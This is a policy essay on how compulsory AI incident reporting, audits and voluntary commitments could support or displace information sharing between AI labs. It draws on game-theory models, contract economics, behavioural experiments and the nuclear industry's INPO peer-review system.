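AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The administration's position changed more. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the organizations best suited to evaluating AI models because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI development.

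The companies have reasons to take a voluntary promise seriously. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify" the four layers later, and it came shortly before elections in which most voters said they preferred candidates who favored stricter rules. A company that ignored the deadlines would give legislators a good argument for making the commitments mandatory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as an achievement in itself.

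Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other", but the text doesn't give them the means to do this. It makes each company responsible for its own technology, as the passages in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* show, and no signatory gets to see another's audit. The companies do promise to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they could question one another at those meetings. Whether competitors could also agree on consequences for a company that fell short depends partly on antitrust law.

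### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would use independent verification organizations, as California's SB 813 does, but would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

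Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would require outside evaluators to report problems they find to the government within 72 hours. A lab could then no longer decide by itself when the government learns of them. Officials might hear about problems sooner, but labs could also become more careful about what they show evaluators beyond the required minimum.

A regulator with evaluators in every lab would be well placed to notice the same flaw at two labs, but it would still need permission to tell one lab what it had learned from the other.

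### What other developers learn

California's yearly summary is the clearest attempt to share lessons from mandatory incident reports. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a report with anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Competing developers will presumably be able to read it too.

Information about an incident will reach other labs late. If a lab discovers an incident on January 10, 2027, its report is due by January 25, but the next yearly summary isn't due until January 2028. By then, most labs will have replaced the models they were using at the time of the incident, and attackers will have had a year to find the same weakness.

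The summary may also contain little information. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of one incident could identify the company even without its name. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which may include the technical detail that another lab would need. And since few events qualify as critical safety incidents, some years there may be nothing to summarize. New York's new office will also issue yearly reports, which will have the same limitations.

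The redacted audit reports in Illinois may be more useful, because they will name the company and appear even in a year without incidents. A lab could compare its rivals' internal controls with its own. It probably won't find jailbreaks or attack methods in the reports, since companies have the most reason to redact those. California's verification organizations will have to summarize their testing methods every year, which could help labs improve their own tests.

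The EU's Code recognizes the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure but leaves companies to arrange this themselves. The AI Office could in principle spot a pattern across several companies' incident reports and warn the others, subject to the AI Act's confidentiality rules, but the Code sets no deadline for doing so.

No American law in force or about to take effect requires a developer to warn a competitor. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address, including cybersecurity and incident response but not sharing information with other developers. An auditor who checks a lab against its framework would therefore have no particular reason to ask whether it had told its rivals about a jailbreak.

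A lab could promise in its own framework to warn other labs. That promise would be enforceable in California, where a large developer that fails to follow its framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report an incident, up to $1 million. In Illinois, an auditor could check the promise from 2028. But a lab that shares voluntarily, without such a promise, risks no penalty when it withholds something, so its lawyers may well advise against putting the promise in writing.

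## How compulsory rules can support or displace voluntary sharing

A reporting law or an audit can change how much labs tell each other even if it doesn't mention sharing between labs. It may help a lab find out that a rival withheld something. It may make sharing riskier, because every warning leaves a record that lawyers and officials can use. It may also give a lab another source of safety information, so the lab loses less if a rival stops sharing.

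The repeated game between two labs needs only one new quantity to cover these effects. In the original version, a lab that loses its rival's trust gets nothing from then on. Now suppose that compulsory reports keep supplying it with some of the rival's information, worth m in each round. As before, b is what a lab gains when its rival shares, c is what it costs to share, q is the chance that the rival notices withholding, and δ is the weight the lab gives the next round. A lab that withholds saves c today. With probability q it then gets m in every later round instead of b − c. Sharing is the better choice if

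c ≤ qδ(b − c − m)/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ c / (c + q(b − c − m)).

The table adds the effects one at a time, with b at 5 throughout. The numbers are illustrative, like those for the original game.

| Situation | c | q | m | Lowest δ at which sharing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory rules | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Audits make withholding easier to notice | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
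| Compulsory reports also reach the other lab | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sharing also creates legal exposure | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |

Audits initially encourage sharing because they double the risk that a lab will lose its partner if it withholds information. The compulsory reports partly offset this by reducing the lab's loss from a break from 3 per round to 2, though sharing is still easier to sustain than it was without any rules. Legal exposure then weakens the incentive to share in two ways. It increases what the lab saves today by withholding from 2 to 3, and it lowers the value of the relationship to only 1 more per round than that of the compulsory reports.

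Two labs with a δ of 0.70 could not keep sharing without rules. They could with audits, or with audits and reports, but not if sharing also exposed them to lawsuits or penalties. Even modest exposure can cancel the benefit. With q at 0.5 and m at 1, the threshold for δ returns to its original 0.73 when c reaches about 2.3. If legal protection lowered c to 1, the threshold would fall to 0.40. The same audit can therefore help or harm voluntary sharing, depending on how it changes what a lab loses by being candid.

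The reports weaken private sharing only to the extent that they duplicate it. If they contained nothing the labs would have told each other, both labs would receive them with or without the private exchange, so m would drop out of the formula and the threshold would stay at 0.57. Under the American laws passed so far, m is probably close to zero. California's yearly summary, for example, could hardly replace a rival's warning.

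The increase in q is less certain than the table suggests. An auditor who reports only to a company's board, as under the White House Accord, tells the company's rivals nothing, and no current law requires auditors to ask whether a lab warned its competitors. An audit like this leaves q at 0.25. If it also raised c to 3, the threshold would rise from 0.73 to 0.86, even with no compulsory reports.

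### Formal contracts and informal promises

Economists first studied this problem in contracts between employers and workers. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) showed that sufficiently effective formal contracts can make every informal contract impossible, including some that would otherwise have worked perfectly.

In one model, a firm wants good work that it can recognize but no court could measure. It promises a bonus for such work but could refuse to pay. The firm keeps its word only because the worker would never believe another promise if it didn't. It can also write an enforceable contract based on something measurable, but rewarding what can be measured can encourage the wrong behavior. Sears, for example, once paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers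 into authorizing unnecessary repairs.

If the enforceable contract is profitable on its own, the firm can fall back on it after breaking a promise. A more accurate measure then makes the promise less believable because it makes the fallback more profitable. If the enforceable contract would lose money on its own, the firm's only fallback is to shut down. A more accurate measure then makes the promise more believable because it raises the profits from the relationship, which the firm would lose by cheating.

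In a worked example by Baker and colleagues, a formal contract can support or displace informal bonuses, depending on how distorted its performance measure is. Distortion is zero when the measure is perfect. Below about 0.92, the firm can't credibly promise any bonus. As distortion rises from 0.92 to about 3.17, the largest credible bonus rises from zero to 74% of the ideal, by the paper's formulas. Past 3.17, the formal contract is no longer profitable on its own, and the credible bonus falls toward 69% as the measure gets worse. Informal promises therefore work best alongside a formal contract that is useful but not quite profitable on its own.

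In the labs' game, m is the fallback. If compulsory reports were nearly as good as private warnings, they would end the warnings, but the labs would lose little. The labs lose more when reports are good enough to weaken the threat that sustains sharing but not good enough to replace the warnings. For example, two labs with q at 0.5, c at 2 and δ at 0.70 can keep sharing as long as m stays below about 1.3. If better reports raise m from 1 to 1.5, sharing collapses and each lab's gain per round falls from 3 to 1.5. The public might still prefer this outcome because it can read published reports but not private warnings.

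Schmidt and Schnitzer (1995), in *The interaction of explicit and implicit contracts*, also found that formal contracts can enlarge or shrink what informal ones achieve. They assume that each party sees everything the other does, but that a court can verify only some of it. Each party keeps the informal agreement because the other threatens to end the relationship if it is broken. Once a court can enforce the whole agreement, that threat no longer deters either of them, because after a betrayal they would sign a contract and carry on. They may then have to pay for a formal contract when an informal agreement used to be enough.

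Schmidt and Schnitzer identify two opposing effects of a contract when a court can enforce only part of the agreement. The contract removes some opportunities to cheat, which makes the informal part easier to keep. But it may also weaken the punishment for cheating, since the parties can still do some business under contract after they stop trusting each other. The contract supports the informal part overall only if the first effect is larger.

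A reporting law best supports voluntary sharing when it covers what labs least want to volunteer. Suppose the labs exchange accounts of embarrassing incidents and descriptions of attackers' methods, each worth 2.5 a round to the receiver. Sharing the incidents reduces the sender's payoff by 1.5, and sharing the methods reduces it by 0.5. With q at 0.25, the threshold for sharing both voluntarily is 0.73, as before. If the law makes the labs disclose the incidents to each other, they only have to sustain the exchange of methods, and the threshold drops to 0.50. If the law covers the methods instead, the labs have to sustain the exchange of incidents without the other exchange as an added incentive, and the threshold rises to 0.86. Mandatory incident reporting only helps in this way if the reports reach other labs with enough detail to be useful, which current American law does not ensure.

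### Giving auditors a reason to look

The formula also assumes that auditors try to find things out. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines that assumption with an evolutionary model, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. In the model, governments pay private regulators to check AI companies.

In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each company they catch behaving unsafely doesn't keep them investing in good tests. When they invest, companies behave safely, so there are few bounties to earn and the regulators stop investing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators all the time, except when they miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. Someone then has to discover what the regulator missed, which may be hard if the failure happened inside a lab.

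An auditor who checked whether labs had withheld warnings would face the same problem. If the auditor were paid only for exposing concealment, it would earn nothing from auditing candid labs.

Han and other co-authors have also studied when regulation is worthwhile. *To Regulate or Not* (2020) models a race for supremacy in which developers repeatedly choose whether to follow safety precautions, which slow them down, or skip them and risk a setback or a reprimand. If supremacy is close, the developers who ignore safety win. But their private interest conflicts with society's only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race some rules would reduce welfare by discouraging risks worth taking. A regulator who can't tell which kind of race is under way could easily choose the wrong rule.

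In a later paper on voluntary safety commitments, Han and colleagues modeled developers who choose whether to sign a pledge and face sanctions only if they sign and then break it. In the short races they modeled, this arrangement produced good outcomes across the conditions they examined, whether other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions. The closest counterpart in current law is California's rule that a large developer must follow its own published framework. None of these models includes warnings between rivals, so they apply to sharing only indirectly.

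### Fines and promises in experiments

Besides changing incentives, rules may change how people understand an obligation. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied parents who collected their children late from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel.

"A Fine Is a Price" reports a study of ten private day-care centers over 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centers, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at these six averaged 8 a week per center before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. After the centers dropped the fine at the end of week 16, the average was about 19. At the other four centers, which had no fine, late pickups started at 10 a week and fell slightly.

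People often cite the daycare study as proof that a fine turns a moral duty into a purchase. Gneezy and Rustichini consider several explanations, including one based on information. The parents' contract gave a closing time but didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have worried that a center would eventually do something serious, such as expel their child. On this explanation, parents concluded from the fine that a small payment was the worst they could expect, and removing it didn't restore their uncertainty. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works this way, and they accept that a very large one would probably have stopped lateness.

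A company could learn the same lesson from a law. Before a legislature acts, a lab that conceals a failure might fear a wide range of consequences, from losing its best researchers to being ordered to withdraw its model. A statute with a maximum penalty of $1 million can make the danger look small and calculable, but only if the lab believes the statute has replaced those other consequences. The investigations of OpenAI in 2026 suggest that companies still face consequences beyond the statutory penalty.

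The day-care result is less certain than its fame suggests. The blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who found that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and complained that he wasn't allowed to speak to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini responded in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) with new data from ten centers over 18 weeks. They recorded each family separately and got the managers' consent for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness again rose after the fine began and did not fall when it ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before, so the fine may have had the most effect on people with the weakest habit of punctuality.

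Other researchers later tried to reproduce the effect by describing the day-care situation to people in online surveys, and found the opposite. Respondents said they would be late less often if they faced a fine, and went back to their earlier answers when it ended. The surveys showed very little sign that fines displaced social motives. People may respond differently to a real fine than to an imaginary one, but the surveys are a reason not to expect the Haifa result everywhere.

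Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, tested a different idea, that partial enforcement can be worse than almost none. They had 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard play a contract game for nine rounds. The first player decided whether to offer a contract, and the second decided whether to honor it. If the second player honored it, each earned $1.50. If the second player broke it and it was not enforced, the second player earned $2.50 and the first earned 20 cents. If it was enforced, the second player earned $1.20 and the first still earned $1.50. Without a contract, each earned 50 cents.

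When enforcement was strong (a 90% chance), cheating didn't pay. When it was medium (50%), cheating paid, but the first player also made money on average by offering a contract, even to a likely cheat, and so had no need to be careful. When it was weak (10%), the first player lost money by trusting a cheat and had to judge whether others could be trusted. In the first three rounds between strangers, players honored 86% of contracts under strong enforcement, 32% under medium and 51% under weak. But under weak enforcement, first players offered a contract only about half the time.

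All the groups then played six more rounds with weak enforcement. The share of contracts that players honored rose from 41% in the fourth round to 77% in the ninth. Bohnet and colleagues interpret this as honesty spreading because cautious partners reward it. A moderately strict audit regime could weaken such caution among labs. If every lab has passed an audit, labs may stop asking whether their rivals deserve trust.

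However, labs aren't strangers to one another. In a control session, eight pairs stayed together throughout, and the second players honored 22 of 23 contracts in the first three rounds, even under the 50% enforcement that had worked badly among strangers. Cooperation lasted until the final round, when nobody offered a contract. This was only one small session, but it is closer to the labs' situation than the rest of the experiment, and it fits the theory of reputation better than the theory that rules drive out honesty.

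Binding agreements can also hide people's motives. Malhotra and Murnighan reported in 2002 that people who cooperate under a binding contract tend to credit the contract for each other's good behavior, which leaves them little basis for trusting each other without it. Magee explains in *Doing Away with Lawyers* that nonbinding promises set expectations but still let each side conclude that the other means well.

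Something similar could happen to disclosure by AI labs. Other labs could learn something about Anthropic from its report of July 30, 2026 because no known law required it. If California had required the report, they would still have learned about the three break-ins, but much less about whether they could trust Anthropic. Compulsory rules may therefore need to leave labs room to do more than the minimum, so that they can still earn a reputation for doing so.

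Enforcement through reputation seems to do less harm than enforcement by contract. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* reports experiments in which reputation systems reinforced trust and contracts did not. This favors letting other labs read audit findings, rather than only penalizing the audited lab in private.

### Whether companies behave like parents and students

Studies of real companies mostly suggest the opposite. In 2002, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger asked whether formal contracts and informal cooperation replace or reinforce each other. Zenger's in-depth survey of senior corporate managers supported the view that contracts help generate trust, according to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. Cao and Lumineau's 2015 meta-analysis, which combined many studies of relations between companies, also found that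 contracts and trust often occur together.

These findings show an association, and causation could run in either direction. Companies that trust each other may take on bigger projects, which need longer contracts. Companies also choose their contracts, while a legislature imposes a reporting duty on labs that may not want it. So although the surveys refute the idea that formal rules always destroy trust, they can't establish that a new law would build it. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, notes that companies often use contracts and informal relations at the same time, and that scholars still disagree about how each affects the other.

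Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, put 629 people, mostly students in Zurich, into small labor markets of seven employers and ten workers. Before trading began, they showed some employers real examples of workers who had repaid high wages with effort, and showed others examples of workers who had not. This gave the employers high or low trust without changing the workers, so the experiment could isolate the effects of trust.

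In the weakest setting, employers could promise any wage and then pay less, and workers could not build a record because identities were randomly reassigned each round. Employers honored their promises in only about one transaction in eight, and their initial trust made no difference to the gains from trade. Trust mattered a great deal in the strongest of the three main settings, where promised wages were binding and employers could recognize workers they had hired before. Trusting employers offered high wages, learned which workers repaid them, and kept rewarding those workers. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start and never learned which workers would repay high ones, so better enforcement gained them little or nothing.

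Bartling and colleagues also ran a version in which every employer could see the recent performance of every hired worker. They used it to show that strong enough enforcement can replace trust.

These results suggest that audits could help most among AI developers that already expect fair dealing from each other, as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to after testing each other's models. A lab that expects its rivals to exploit whatever it tells them may never share enough to find out otherwise, no matter what auditors reveal about past conduct. Getting such a lab to share might take something closer to full transparency, where each lab can see how every other has behaved.

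The comparison between parents and companies is imperfect. A parent who feels guilty about keeping a teacher late is responding to a personal relationship, while a corporation doesn't feel guilt and has lawyers and a budget for penalties. It is therefore unlikely to stop sharing because of a loss of moral feeling. But individual researchers do much of the sharing, and some of them probably do it out of professional duty. If every message to a rival needs legal approval, they may stop sending messages even if they still feel that duty. In the model, this appears as a higher c, with no change in anyone's values.

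A law that applies to every lab is also less insulting than a contract one partner demands of another, because it doesn't imply that, say, OpenAI distrusts Anthropic in particular. On the other hand, students in the experiments played for only about $15, while a lab that discloses a serious failure may face lawsuits and a delayed release. Large stakes make people calculate more carefully, so rules probably affect labs more by changing costs and the chance of detection than by changing motives.

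### The Forum's warning about reporting duties

The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in an information exchange exposes AI companies to reporting requirements, they "will rationally limit what they share". It therefore wants lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, define reportable incidents precisely, and give companies enough time to analyze an incident properly before a report is due.

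The logic is sound but limited. A lab that warns its peers about a failure creates a dated record that it knew about the failure, which raises c because reporting deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. The receiving lab might also prefer not to get a warning if it made the lab legally aware of a failure in its own model, which would lower b. In the last row of the earlier table, cutting b from 5 to 4 leaves the labs with no net loss from a break. The threshold then reaches 1, so reputation can't sustain sharing between labs that value the future even slightly less than the present.

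This warning applies only to a limited extent today, because little of what the Forum's members exchange would count as a "critical safety incident" under California's narrow definition. For example, a lab can tell its rivals about a new jailbreak without having to report it to the state. The warning applies more to broader rules, such as the expanded incident reporting proposed in California under Executive Order N-9-26.

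The Forum gives no example of a member that held something back because of a reporting duty. Its members also have a stake in how broad the duties are, since they would have to comply with them. The Forum wants the companies that must report to help write the definitions. Those companies can tell meaningful events from noise, but they also have a reason to leave out events that would embarrass them.

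The members have already made sharing less risky by other means. Under their agreement, a company may use what it learns only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, detecting threats and planning for incidents. A lab that passes on a jailbreak therefore has some assurance that its rival won't use it to win customers. The Forum says that the exchange led to concrete safety improvements in its first year. It doesn't describe the improvements, but if they are substantial, the members have something to lose from a badly designed law.

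Critics of voluntary channels can reply that keeping information from the public also does harm. Suppose all six members learn that a technique makes their models give useful help with a biological weapon, and each fixes its own model within days. The exchange has worked as intended, but officials may not know that someone could have used the technique for months, and a developer outside the Forum may still have the flaw. The Forum's listed permitted uses all concern making AI safer, but none expressly covers warning the public or the authorities. The Forum is exploring how to share with governments, and for now its members decide what governments learn through that channel.

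Lawmakers can address much of the Forum's concern without leaving everything to its members. The duty to report should depend on what happened, whether or not the lab told a competitor. A lab that hid a break-in from its peers would then still have to report it. Sharing would still make it harder to hide a break-in from the state, but there is no reason for a law to protect a lab's ability to do that. The remaining drawback is that a warning may become evidence in a lawsuit, which lawmakers can deal with separately.

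The Forum could also test its prediction. New York's 72-hour reporting rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. If the Forum published the number of warnings its members exchanged, by type, in the year before that date and the year after, outsiders could see whether sharing fell and whether it fell most for the incidents the law covers.

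## Nuclear power: peer review beside a strong regulator

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but stuck open, so the reactor kept losing coolant. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began in almost exactly the same way on March 28, 1979. Davis-Besse's operators found the open valve in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island misread similar signs and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

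An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned 13 months before the accident that operators needed clearer instructions. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that heeding this warning could have prevented it. In April 1978, an engineer at another utility raised a similar concern with Babcock & Wilcox. The company took nine months to reply and never told its other customers. It also hadn't told customers about the nine times relief valves had stuck open at plants of its design.

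Three Mile Island was badly prepared to use such warnings anyway. Analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from other plants, and the reports sometimes took months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

The commission's findings describe inattention more than rivalry. Fear of losing its good reputation can make a company share information it knows is important, but at Babcock & Wilcox the warning got lost before the company had decided whether to share it.

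### How INPO works

The commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", because meeting the government's requirements wasn't enough. In 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Blandford and May (2012), in *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, call it a private regulatory bureaucracy that plant operators fund directly. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record.

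INPO evaluates each plant by sending a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, a plant could then expect a visit about every 17 months. The team judges the plant against standards higher than the legal minimum and presents its findings to the utility's senior executives. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

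INPO keeps these ratings from the public, but its president has shown them to the heads of all the member utilities at a closed annual meeting. Chief executives are likely to care what these peers think, and one with a badly rated plant has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could hurt them too.

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the best-known account of this system and credits it with transforming safety after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the utilities' collective reputation, which any one of them could ruin. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how peer pressure worked inside the industry but weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevented.

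INPO also runs an exchange of operating experience, which addresses the failure of 1977 more directly. Its staff are responsible for studying events at every plant, picking out those that could happen elsewhere, and sending reports to the other operators, so that a plant in Pennsylvania would learn about a stuck valve at one in Ohio.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities sponsor, receives INPO's evaluation reports and has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums. It covers damage to plants and part of the cost of buying replacement power. GAO found that companies insuring plants against liability to the public did not receive the reports.

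But INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can do that.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of INPO's influence was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's top two executives. A year later, INPO gave the plant its lowest rating, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low".

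In March 1986, operators mishandled the control rods that regulate the reactor. Pate met the two executives privately and complained that the company hadn't trained its operators on similar earlier events at other plants. Sharing experience could not help a plant whose staff weren't taught the lessons. For AI, this suggests auditors should check both whether a lab sent warnings to its rivals and what it did with the warnings it received from them.

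The NRC also criticized the plant's management in a June 1986 assessment, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. By then INPO had raised the rating slightly, to 4. Neither organization knew that operators were sleeping on shift. Six General Electric engineers, hired by Philadelphia Electric to make the control room more professional, discovered it. They told the company's management, without result, and then went to the NRC, which on March 31, 1987 ordered the plant to shut down. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*.

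INPO pressed harder after the shutdown. In August, Pate told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but would not fix the underlying problems, which he blamed on headquarters. Executives still saw the problem as mainly one of the plant and its operators. In December, the chief operating officer at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from the company's internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts, and an INPO manager was soon reading a stack of documents about seven inches thick, including an interview that described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

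On January 11, 1988, Pate sent the board committee a 12-page letter that called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to show it to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29 and accepted that management was responsible (Austin, 1988). He resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

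The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's fine was much smaller at $1.25 million, though it was a record at the time. One reactor restarted in May 1989 and the other in December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

More than two years of confidential ratings, letters and private meetings had failed to change the company. INPO had correctly diagnosed the problem, but executives could ignore it as long as the plant kept running. Once the plant was closed, they needed approval to restart it, and Pate's criticism became much more dangerous to them. He also strengthened that criticism by sharing it with more people. INPO's confidentiality gave less protection to a company that had resisted its advice for years than to companies that were candid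 with it.

### What INPO shares with the regulator

INPO and the NRC have divided safety information between them since the early 1980s. Utilities must report certain events, such as reactor shutdowns, directly to the NRC, which publishes the reports. INPO keeps its analysis of those events and its evaluations of plants private.

Since August 1990, NRC inspectors stationed at the plants have had to read each evaluation and check that the utility has told the NRC about any significant safety problem in it. The rules GAO examined barred the inspectors from keeping or copying the report or using it as a basis for regulatory action. Together, these rules protected the utility's candor without letting it hide a serious problem that the law required it to report. The Frontier Model Forum has asked to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. That separation could allow a similar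 arrangement if officials could look at what the labs share.

INPO told GAO that if it published its evaluations, utilities would become defensive and aim to satisfy requirements instead of seeking excellence, and their employees would be less open with INPO's teams. The argument is plausible, although INPO also benefited from avoiding public scrutiny of its own work.

Because of this secrecy, roughly one safety warning in sixteen reached plant operators but not the public. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year about possible safety problems, and over two years it dropped about 12 more because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, NRC staff stopped drafting a notice about faulty relief valve settings because INPO's report had come out. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

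Private review also replaced some government inspection. In 1981, a special NRC team inspected the management of ten plants. The agency then cut these inspections to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive. This shows that a regulator may inspect less when an industry seems to be checking itself, although GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO this way by 1991.

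### *Critical Mass* and voluntary reports

In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on operating experience. INPO had been giving the reports to the NRC since 1982 on condition that the agency keep them confidential, as Judge Harry Edwards noted in an earlier ruling in the case. The NRC refused to release them, and the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

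In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal by seven votes to four. Under an older test, the government could treat commercial information as confidential if releasing it would probably make such information harder to obtain or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The court kept that test for information companies must provide. For information they volunteer, the court asked only whether the supplier would normally keep it from the public.

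A voluntary report therefore got stronger protection than a compulsory report with the same contents. This encouraged companies to share with the government, but it also gave them another reason to oppose reporting duties.

The distinction lasted until 2019, when the Supreme Court, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, saw no good reason to give "confidential" two such different meanings. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that commercial information now qualifies if its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is necessary. INPO's reports would probably still qualify, though the test would now be how INPO and the NRC treat them rather than whether INPO provides them voluntarily.

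### The safety record

American plants became much more reliable after INPO was founded. In 1980, the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. Over the same period, the average capacity factor, which is a plant's output as a share of what it would produce at constant full power, rose from about 56% to 88%. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

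No one can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every American operator joined and there are no similar plants without peer review to compare them with. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules, utilities improved operator training, and staff gained experience with the machines. Some poorly performing plants closed, which raised the average.

Changes in ownership mattered as well. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) studies the breakup of utilities that had both generated and delivered power, and cites similar changes elsewhere. When some Indian states moved their power plants into separate companies, forced outages at the coal-fired plants fell by 25%. INPO had no role at those plants, so reliability can improve for other reasons.

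Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety, as Davis-Besse showed again in 2002. Workers repairing the lid of its reactor vessel found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole through the steel over several years, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressurized coolant. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the corrosion. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, called it the closest the country had come to disaster since Three Mile Island.

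This time, a warning from another plant had reached Davis-Besse. After dangerous cracks were found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2001, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to look for them. Davis-Besse's owner persuaded the agency to let the plant keep running until February 2002, several weeks past the original deadline. The owner later agreed to pay $28 million over false statements to the NRC about its earlier inspections. The case is evidence against relying on private review or compulsory reports alone, but the NRC's demand for an inspection did lead to the discovery.

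Peer review was weaker internationally. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, to share experience and review one another's plants. Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, a plant might go about six years between reviews, and these focused on daily operation rather than the plant's design or its preparations for a severe accident. The tsunami at Fukushima exposed weaknesses in both the design and the preparations. WANO then decided to review plants every four years and broaden the reviews.

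WANO also had no international regulator backing it. In Japan, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a utility that ignored its peers had less to fear from officials than Philadelphia Electric did. It is uncertain whether an INPO-style review would have led Fukushima's owner to build higher defenses, but WANO's reviewers were hardly looking for inadequate defenses.

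### Whether competition harmed safety

For INPO's first two decades, most American utilities were local monopolies. A company in Pennsylvania could warn one in Ohio about a faulty valve without losing customers. That makes INPO a doubtful model for AI developers, who compete for the same customers and researchers. But from the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear plants to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets, so researchers can compare those plants with the ones that utilities kept.

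Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes at those that stayed under price regulation. Her measures included fires, unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety at the sold plants seemed to improve, even though earlier research had found that such sales raised output by about ten percentage points.

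Hausman suggests that competition made accidents more expensive for owners. A running nuclear plant made large profits in these markets, and an accident could stop it for months. Regulated utilities had less to lose because they could pass many of their costs on to customers. She stresses that this incentive depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. It may also fail at a plant about to close permanently, because its owner has little future profit to protect.

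Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in Hausman's data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without data from 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman has published a reply. Even Lei and Tsai's results show no sign that competition made plants less safe, though both analyses could miss rare catastrophes.

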